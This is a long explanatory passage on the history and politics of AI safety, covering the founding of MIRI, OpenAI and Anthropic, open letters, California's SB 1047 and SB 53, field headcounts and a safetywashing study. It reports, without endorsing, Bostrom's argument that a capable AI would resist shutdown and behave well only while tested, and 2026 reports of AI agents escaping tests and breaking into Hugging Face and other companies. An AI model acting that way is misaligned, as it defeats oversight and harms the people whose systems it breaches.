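In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the arrival of machines more capable than people. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the institute changed direction in 2005, when its staff realised that such a machine might harm or even exterminate humanity. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Also in 2005, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Members of the two groups exchanged ideas on mailing lists for years. A few private donors supported the early work, and only a minority of members had a background in technical AI research.

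In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, even a trivial one such as making paperclips. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and impossible to achieve once the machine is switched off. A paperclip machine would therefore have a reason to resist its operators and take materials that people need, even if it felt no hostility towards them. Tests might not reveal the problem, because a clever enough machine would behave well until it no longer had to. Critics often object to the assumption of a single fixed goal, since engineers do not program goals into today's language models. The concern about tests depends less on that assumption, because any system that can recognise a test could behave differently during it.

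Bostrom also argued in the book that the first project to build such a machine might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He meant this as part of the warning, but it gave readers who believed him a reason to build one first.

### Eighty people in Puerto Rico

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, invited about 80 AI researchers, executives and other experts to San Juan. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no journalists attended, and participants agreed not to share one another's statements without permission. In *2015*, the institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) recalls that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting, and that "essentially everyone" there had signed an open letter on AI safety by the end. This is the organisers' account, but thousands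 of other people later signed the letter.

The letter called for research to make AI more reliable and beneficial. Researchers could accept this much more easily than Paul Berg's 1974 request, because it meant starting new work without stopping any. The letter did not mention extinction, so researchers who thought Bostrom was wrong could also sign it.

Days later the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for this research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him explaining that leading AI researchers were saying safety mattered and he agreed with them. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 shared the first $7 million. Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how donations and careers can do the most good. Campos and Schiff report that the foundation had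 given the field $330 million by 2023.

### Three companies and their reasons

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. It was the first company that openly set out to build *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually defined as AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Legg knew the warning about AGI well, and in 2011 called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AGI, introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, who was the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute and became DeepMind's first investor.

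Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 alarmed some of the people who took the warning seriously. A lawsuit later made public their private messages, which appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement". In November he suggested requiring the new organisation's board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

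OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit. Elon Musk wanted it to announce a $1 billion commitment to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. OpenAI later said that he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. Within weeks of the opening, a correspondent whose name is omitted from the published emails warned Musk that sharing AI research openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that the organisation could become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that openness helped with recruitment for the time being.

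Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) traces the split to disagreements about safety. Some of Anthropic's early funding came from people who had also funded efforts to warn about AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led its first investment round of $124 million. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, invested about $500 million.

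### Did they bring safety in, or add to a race?

Defenders of these foundings point out that a handful of companies do most advanced AI research, and that outsiders cannot easily study the strongest systems or influence the people who build them. Campos and Schiff credit OpenAI's early research with helping to make safety a respectable academic subject. They single out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei wrote with Paul Christiano and others. Anthropic says it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up AI progress. It released Claude in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

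In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on AI safety, argues that the leading AI companies all grew out of the movement that now warns about them, and that without its ideas hardly anyone would be talking about AGI. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, also blames the movement for a race to spread harmful systems. Some of the 17 AI safety experts McLean (2024) interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* partly agree, and listed encouraging a race among the field's mistakes.

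The emails show that OpenAI was competing with DeepMind from the start. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to the staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". DeepMind's program AlphaGo went on to beat the world champion at Go, and according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the win helped drive Chinese investment in advanced AI.

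Research on safety could also speed up development. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for teaching machines goals that are hard to write down, by training a system on people's choices between pairs of its outputs. OpenAI later used the method to make a language model follow instructions, which made ChatGPT better behaved and much easier to sell.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI that people have argued about for years. Critics say it accelerated AI by helping OpenAI succeed. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps slightly later, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. This is a reasonable defence of one grant, because money is easy to replace. It is a weaker defence of the people who founded and led the company. If every contributor could say that someone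 else would have stepped in, nobody would be responsible for the new competitor they created together.

OpenAI's founders certainly added a competitor on purpose. They probably also meant what they wrote about safety, since they gave it as a reason in private. Google had strong commercial reasons to develop AI anyway, and in 2017 its researchers published the design that modern language models depend on. The founders therefore probably made the race start sooner but did not cause it. Whether their safety research was worth the lost time depends on how dangerous the systems turn out to be, which is what people disagreed about in the first place.

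### How a small network became influential

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines four activities through which this community recruits members and spreads its ideas: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. It illustrates the usual route into the community with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums about the future of AI. The student then takes a job building language models, spends the evenings reading safety papers on the same forums, and eventually notices that the community is also influencing companies, universities and governments.

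Money helped at each stage. Shazeda Ahmed, who led the study, told Hendrix that Bankman-Fried's foundation sometimes paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research. Some regarded this as an ordinary grant and did not ask what the donor wanted to achieve. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says the community set up its own think tanks and polling organisations. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says donors have also paid for journalists to work in major newsrooms.

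The network's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), found similar evidence in 2023 when it surveyed people in the field about what had most influenced their careers. According to *The Case for AI Safety Capacity-Building Work*, 60% listed a programme or organisation that it was funding among their top four influences, and 25% named university groups. These figures support Ahmed's account of how people entered the field, but they cannot show how many would have entered without the funder's help, because it surveyed people who had already done so or seemed promising.

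The community placed its members where a few people make important decisions, so it did not need to convert most AI researchers, unlike the committed minority in the naming game, which has to convert the majority. In some cases those people were already friends. Open Philanthropy disclosed with its OpenAI grant that its director, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Christiano, and was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Ahmed says that not everyone was this open, and that she saw forum posts advising people not to mention links to effective altruism.

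True ideas also spread through friends and grants, so this history does not make the warning false. But friends and funders may not check each other's work strictly, and forum posts do not go through formal peer review. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample was small, and only one person assessed it. However, McLean found the field more divided than outsiders might suppose.

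### Two letters and a sentence

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in the field, and Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier in March. No leading company announced a pause.

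In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the danger. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei.

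The heads of the three companies could sign the sentence because it required nothing specific of them. It named no measure, deadline or responsible party. Their companies had reached the third step on the five-step scale, accepting the danger in words. The warning was heavily diluted compared with the March letter's demands, although a different organisation wrote it and many of its signatories had never wanted a pause. It was also more useful with politicians. That November the British government held an international summit on AI safety and announced a new institute to test advanced models.

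In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a narrower request. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They asked companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and outside experts
- support open criticism
- refrain from punishing employees who go public after other channels have failed

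Part of this had already happened. In May, after the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to cancel departing employees' shares if they would not sign agreements never to criticise it, the company said that it would not enforce the agreements. The letter cannot have caused that decision, though some of its signatories had helped to expose the practice. In July, *The Washington Post* reported a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI had illegally barred staff from raising safety risks with regulators. California gave some employees legal protection in 2025. The employees had asked for much less than the pause letter had, since companies could agree to all four of their requests without changing any models.

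### Twenty per cent of the computers

OpenAI made a more specific commitment in July 2023. It announced a team called *Superalignment*, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The team was to have 20% of the computing power the company had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

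Even so, OpenAI apparently did not deliver the promised computing power. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing several unnamed sources, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for it and that the team never came close to its 20%. Sutskever and Leike had both resigned that month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic.

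Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise, and neither could the board Altman had once proposed as a safeguard. In November 2023 it had dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. More than 700 of about 770 employees sided with Altman and threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board did not present the dispute as one about safety, but the outcome showed that its legal authority gave it less power than the employees had through their ability to leave.

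### Why some experts reject the warning

Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests based on faulty face recognition. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The companies' behaviour gives the argument some support, since OpenAI and Google opposed a binding law the year after their leaders signed the statement on extinction. But the argument does not explain why Hinton gave up his job, or why people with no shares in AI companies are worried.

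Two computer scientists at Princeton University, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), make the fullest case against the warning in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to be as important as electricity and to spread about as slowly. They argue that a new method must first become a useful product, and people and organisations must then change how they work, before it has much effect. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power because they had to reorganise production around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

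Narayanan and Kapoor also think that safety concerns slow the spread of AI where mistakes have serious consequences. One hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had looked accurate in tests but missed two thirds of real cases. Such failures make institutions cautious, and regulators can require caution. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to remain in control of advanced AI, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They would prepare society to withstand many kinds of failure. They think drastic restrictions meant to prevent a superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

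Some of their evidence has dated quickly. They described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but Fletcher and Vu Khan cite Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, comparing Claude's coding with that of the company's best engineers. This does not refute their main argument, which is about how fast society adopts AI rather than how fast AI improves. A stronger objection is that some dangers do not depend on adoption. A system could escape control inside the company that trains it, before any hospital or factory buys it.

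In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price had already answered an earlier group of sceptics by arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggests that a technology which might kill everyone should be at least that safe. On this view, the burden of proof falls on people who dismiss the danger, who need extremely strong evidence, far stronger than is needed to raise it.

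Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median of the outcomes they consider possible. They could be right even if there were a 5% chance of catastrophe, and Price's argument is about that 5%. But his principle shows only that the danger deserves attention, not that a pause or a ban is the right response, because those measures have their own costs and risks. A low burden of proof can justify funding research and requiring companies to report accidents, but a long halt to development would need better evidence.

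### What survived of California's bill

In 2024 California nearly enacted SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The amendments removed a proposed regulatory agency and limited the state's power to seek penalties before harm occurred.

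The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones used for sensitive purposes might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and independent checks. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025.

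| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Large companies must do the same |
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed after publishing a report on the model |
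| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

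Newsom's objection to selecting models by size cannot fully explain his veto of SB 1047, because he later signed SB 53, which also selects models by size but imposes much lighter duties. The companies' position changed in the same way, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

The new law added one useful duty by requiring large companies to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also forbids them to make materially false statements about such risks. Still, SB 53 clearly adopted SB 1047 in weakened form. The vetoed bill would have required a company to judge whether a model was safe enough to release, and to withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. SB 53 requires a company to publish its own rules and follow them, but sets no standard for how strict those rules must be.

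## AI safety's numbers, money and meaning

California's SB 53 leaves each large AI company to decide how much safety work is enough. Outsiders who want to know how much of it the companies do have only rough headcounts and a few financial figures, and the word "safety" means something different in nearly every count.

### About 1,100 people in 2025

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online forum post, estimates that 604 people worked on technical AI safety that year and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Both numbers are *full-time equivalents* (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. The same author estimated about 300 and 100 for 2022.

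The author listed organisations, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an "intuitive guess". The technical list has 67 active organisations, from a British government institute with 50 people to researchers working alone. It leaves out people who study AI safety in university departments or companies that don't use the label, and those who work on it only occasionally.

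Readers from the listed organisations corrected the guesses both upward and downward. One wrote that the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had about 18 technical staff, not ten. Another thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed at a Cambridge research centre worked on the risks of very advanced AI. A third reader noticed that each revision of the count had also raised the figures for past years, and suggested the true technical total might be 50% to 100% higher, which would make it roughly 900 to 1,200.

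The growth figures are even less reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts technical growth at 21% a year, but assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. This assumption makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. The increase from 100 to 500 non-technical staff is probably overstated, because part of it comes from a longer list of organisations. It seems safe to say that the field had between one and two thousand people in 2025 and had grown quickly.

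### How many developers for each safety researcher?

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, Olson (2026) suggested that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

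The 2025 field count lists only 85 technical safety researchers at the first three companies and has no entry for xAI. The two sources differ most on OpenAI, where the field count lists 15 people and Mentat reports about 200. A few months of hiring cannot explain a thirteenfold difference. The field count includes only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. Olson's total has no stated definition and may include people who write policy or stop customers from misusing a chatbot.

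| Who counts as safety staff | People | Other company employees for each |
|---|---|---|
| Technical teams at three companies, 2025 | 85 | about 128 |
| Olson's count at four companies, March 2026 | 373 | about 28 |
| The whole field, inside and outside companies, 2025 | 1,104 | about 10 |

The answer drops from 128 to 10 with no change in staff. It also depends on who counts as a developer, since the 11,000 employees include lawyers and salespeople. If only half of the employees build AI, Olson's figure of 28 falls to about 14. None of these shares can be compared with the critical-mass figures from laboratory games.

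The trend in the ratio of safety researchers to developers may matter more than its current level. A reader of the field count estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If that number grows by 35% a year and the number of technical safety researchers grows by 21%, the ratio falls by about 40% in five years.

Headcounts are also becoming a poorer measure of effort, because AI now does much of the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A small safety team with plenty of computing power could now do the work of a larger one, but so could the teams it is trying to keep up with.

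### Sharing the worry without working on it

Far more researchers take the danger seriously than work on it. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad. Even the lower share is more than 1,000 people, about as many as were working on AI safety worldwide two years later, according to the field count.

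About 15% of the people invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. The probabilities were also rough. Other respondents gave a higher median, 10%, for extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI, even though this cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. The answers are better evidence of widespread unease than of any particular risk. They are also three years old, and AI has improved enormously since.

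About 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Supporting more research requires nothing of developers, and most of the same people also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. A researcher can hold both views and keep building AI. Counting these people as part of the warning group would make it look much larger, but would not show how many would support a demand to slow down.

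### Four hundred to one, or six per cent

Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. That $141 billion is more than 400 times the roughly $330 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by 2023.

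That comparison exaggerates the gap. It compares one donor's grants up to 2023 with one company's capital three years later, and leaves out whatever Anthropic spends on safety. A fairer measure would be how a single company splits its budget between the two kinds of work.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers report how they divide their computing power, and gave the company's own figures. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI took about 12%.

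IT之家 reports that Anthropic cautioned that its 6% share does not measure total safety effort, because safety research often needs much less computing power than training a large model. That caveat is reasonable, since a researcher who spends a month reading a model's outputs uses almost no computing power, while a single training run can use an enormous amount. But the company also chose the week and decided what counted as safety. The 6% cannot be compared directly with the 20% OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team, because they are shares of different totals.

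### Who employs the field

The companies that the field warns about also employ some of its members. In the 2025 count, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta employ 110 of the 1,104 people, or 10%. If Olson's figure of 373 replaces the count's 85 technical staff, and all 373 do technical work, the companies employ about 42% of the technical field. The true share is probably in between.

An employer can influence research without asking anyone to falsify a result, as happened with the leaded petrol research at Robert Kehoe's laboratory. The employer can choose the questions, decide what to publish, and close a team whose findings it dislikes. Researchers may also avoid awkward questions to keep their jobs or their access to unreleased models.

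The questions researchers study have changed. The count lists 122 people working on interpretability, a third of them at Anthropic, but only eight on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how a very capable machine would pursue its goals. The two oldest organisations on the technical list, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, both left it in 2024. Company money is one possible reason for the change, since interpretability may also help engineers repair a product. A simpler explanation is that language models now exist, so researchers can examine their inner workings and test ideas, whereas in 2005 they could only theorise.

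Evidence of control over publication is stronger. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data and let them interview staff, but kept the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where they relied on information Anthropic had removed.

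This is much better than the Ethyl Corporation's veto over the Bureau of Mines, because readers of METR's report at least know that evidence is missing, although they cannot check the reasoning. The published conclusion was not flattering to the company either. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate came out while the company was preparing to go public, and less than two months after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down.

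Chan and Huamani add that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A company could withdraw both, so METR still depends on the firms it examines.

Companies can also lose the researchers who worry most about safety. By August 2024, nearly half of the people at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI had left, according to a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). If such departures are common, published company research will increasingly come from people who are comfortable with how their company behaves.

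All of this is evidence that companies have the means and motive to influence safety research, but not that their researchers reach wrong conclusions. Testing whether they do would require comparing studies of the same question by company staff and by outsiders, and outsiders can rarely examine the same models.

### How "AI safety" came to mean four things

Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about a machine that escapes human control, but the 2015 open letter from Puerto Rico called for reliable and beneficial AI, a goal that fits almost any good engineering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* connected the two ideas the following year by discussing accidents, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases. A much more capable machine with the same fault could do far more damage, so researchers could study catastrophic risks through small accidents.

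The term "AI safety" came to include bias as companies began to sell language models to the public and had to show that the models did not insult or discriminate against customers. Developers often tested for bias alongside other dangers and reported the results together. The term also came to include security because people feared that criminals or hostile states would misuse AI. By 2025 it had become so broad that that year's field count included both Lakera, a company that protects chatbots from attack, and the AI Now Institute, which mostly studies the power of technology firms and the harm AI already does.

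In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. In February Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, narrowed its focus to serious harms such as cyberattacks and weapons, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

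If the word "safety" covers many different problems, a company can report progress on safety while the danger the original group warned about stays the same. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined their suspicion that many tests presented as measures of safety really measure how capable a model is, so that a company could raise its safety scores just by training a larger model.

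They first gave each model a capability score. They took its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which test things like mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and put them on the same scale. A standard technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of the 12 that best separated one model from another. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. In symbols, if *B* is the table of scaled results and *PC*₁ holds the weights, the capability score of model *i* is

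(*B* · *PC*₁)*ᵢ*

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For example, if four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, the correlation is 80%. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

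| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
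| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves well in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

QuALITY looks out of place on a list of safety tests because a model's score on it mostly measures how well the model reads. Researchers do use it in work on *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do.

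Scores on TruthfulQA, whose name suggests a test of honesty, track general capability almost as closely as scores on one college entrance exam track scores on another. The correlations with the computing power used in training were about as high. Scores on the two tests at the bottom of the table get worse as capability rises. On the sycophancy test, more capable models flattered their users more, so training a larger model would worsen the score.

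Small differences in how calibration is measured can matter a lot. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. One measure of calibration error had a 20% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while the Brier score, which many researchers also use to measure calibration, had a 95.5% correlation. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a more accurate model can score better without being better calibrated.

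Developers have already misused such tests, according to Ren and colleagues. BBQ, a set of questions about bias, comes in two versions. One leaves out the facts needed to answer, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The other supplies those facts and serves only as a comparison. Google DeepMind reported results on the second version as a measure of safety, even though they have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

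There is good reason to take the study seriously. Its senior author, Dan Hendrycks, helped create ETHICS, so one of the study's worst results counts against his own work. He also runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, so he had no wish to dismiss AI safety.

A test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are safer in that respect. The correlation means only that safety researchers cannot take credit for the improvement, and that the test will not reveal a danger that grows with capability. A comparison across many models also does not settle whether a particular technique works. A researcher who applies a new method to one model and improves its Brier score may well have made it better calibrated. The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are also far weaker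 than those of late 2026, and the correlations may have changed.

Ren and colleagues want to reserve the term "AI safety" for research goals that measurements can distinguish from general AI progress. That rule is sensible for deciding what extra research to fund, but it is too narrow as a definition of safety because some work advances both safety and general progress. For example, people will need a way to supervise machines whose knowledge exceeds their own, and this would still be a safety problem if solving it also made the machines more useful.

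### Allies gained and a demand lost

The case for defining AI safety broadly is mostly political. People who lost a job or a loan because of a biased program can already sue, vote and speak to journalists, while nobody has yet experienced losing control of a superintelligence. Outside audits, accident reports and whistleblower protection would help against both discrimination and catastrophe, and a legislature is more likely to pass them if people concerned about each problem ask for them together. A broad field also attracts engineers who would never join a campaign against extinction but would work on making a chatbot more reliable, and some of their methods may also help prevent extinction.

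However, each group asks for something different. People worried about bias may want a better product, while people worried about losing control may want the company not to build it. If both demands are called "safety", a company can meet the cheaper one and truthfully say that it has invested in safety. Officials could respond to concerns about "nanotechnology" in a similar way once the word covered both toxic particles and self-copying machines.

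How AI safety is defined may matter less than whether anyone counts its parts separately. Olson's figure of 373 people and Anthropic's 6% would both be far more informative if they were split into catastrophe, bias, security and reliability. A company that had to publish this breakdown could use the broad term without hiding how little it did about any one danger.

### Does talk of extinction sell shares?

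Anthropic's plan to sell shares gave a new example to critics who say that warnings of an all-powerful machine serve the companies' interests. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the company reportedly filed confidential papers for the sale, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, days before it called on AI laboratories to slow down or pause. Outside observers linked the filing to the call. The timing gives the critics some support, but a company that sincerely feared the technology and needed money to develop it might also have done both in the same week.

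Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), mentioned the risk of extinction only briefly and played down the danger. He thinks that AI could well kill everyone, and so was looking for mentions of the risk. If talk of extinction attracts investors, it should be prominent in a document written for them. The opening pages instead describe a "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", and a legal duty to balance investors' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity.

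A prospectus is written cautiously, and companies may talk differently to other audiences. Fortune (2024) described a reputation for safety as a way to attract scarce AI researchers, which gives a company reason to employ safety staff whatever it thinks of their findings. The charge is therefore more convincing about "safety" in the broad sense, a word that reassures customers, recruits and legislators while committing the company to very little. A specific warning that the product might kill everyone is harder to use in marketing, and leads people to ask why the company is still building it. Anthropic's answer to investors, as Mowshowitz reads it, was that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

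## The warnings of 2026 inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a *scaling policy*, a company's own rules about the protections it needs before it trains or releases a more capable model. The first version committed Anthropic to pause if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its rivals did. According to the unsigned web page *What's Happening Now*, the February 2026 revision commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but constrains it much less than the first version did. If every company promised only to match the others, none would have to strengthen its safety efforts first.

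By September, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly warning about their employers' work, and both chief executives had said the industry should slow down.

### A break-in and a petition

In June Anthropic published a report on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the work further. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes the report's most discussed sentence, that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Press coverage later made this warning stronger. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, based on agency reports, described the sentence as a call to slow or suspend development, not just to have the option of doing so.

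In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies during tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both companies had been running the models without some of the protections they use on public versions.

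Later that month, employees of every leading American AI company signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan, who work on AI policy, reported more than 1,300 signers. That is over three times Olson's March count of 373 safety staff, so many of the signers probably did not work on safety.

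Such a large group had leverage, since OpenAI's staff had reversed Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 by threatening to leave. But the signers made their request to the government and did not ask their employers to change anything. Amodei signed the request, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it from their official accounts.

### A resignation and an essay

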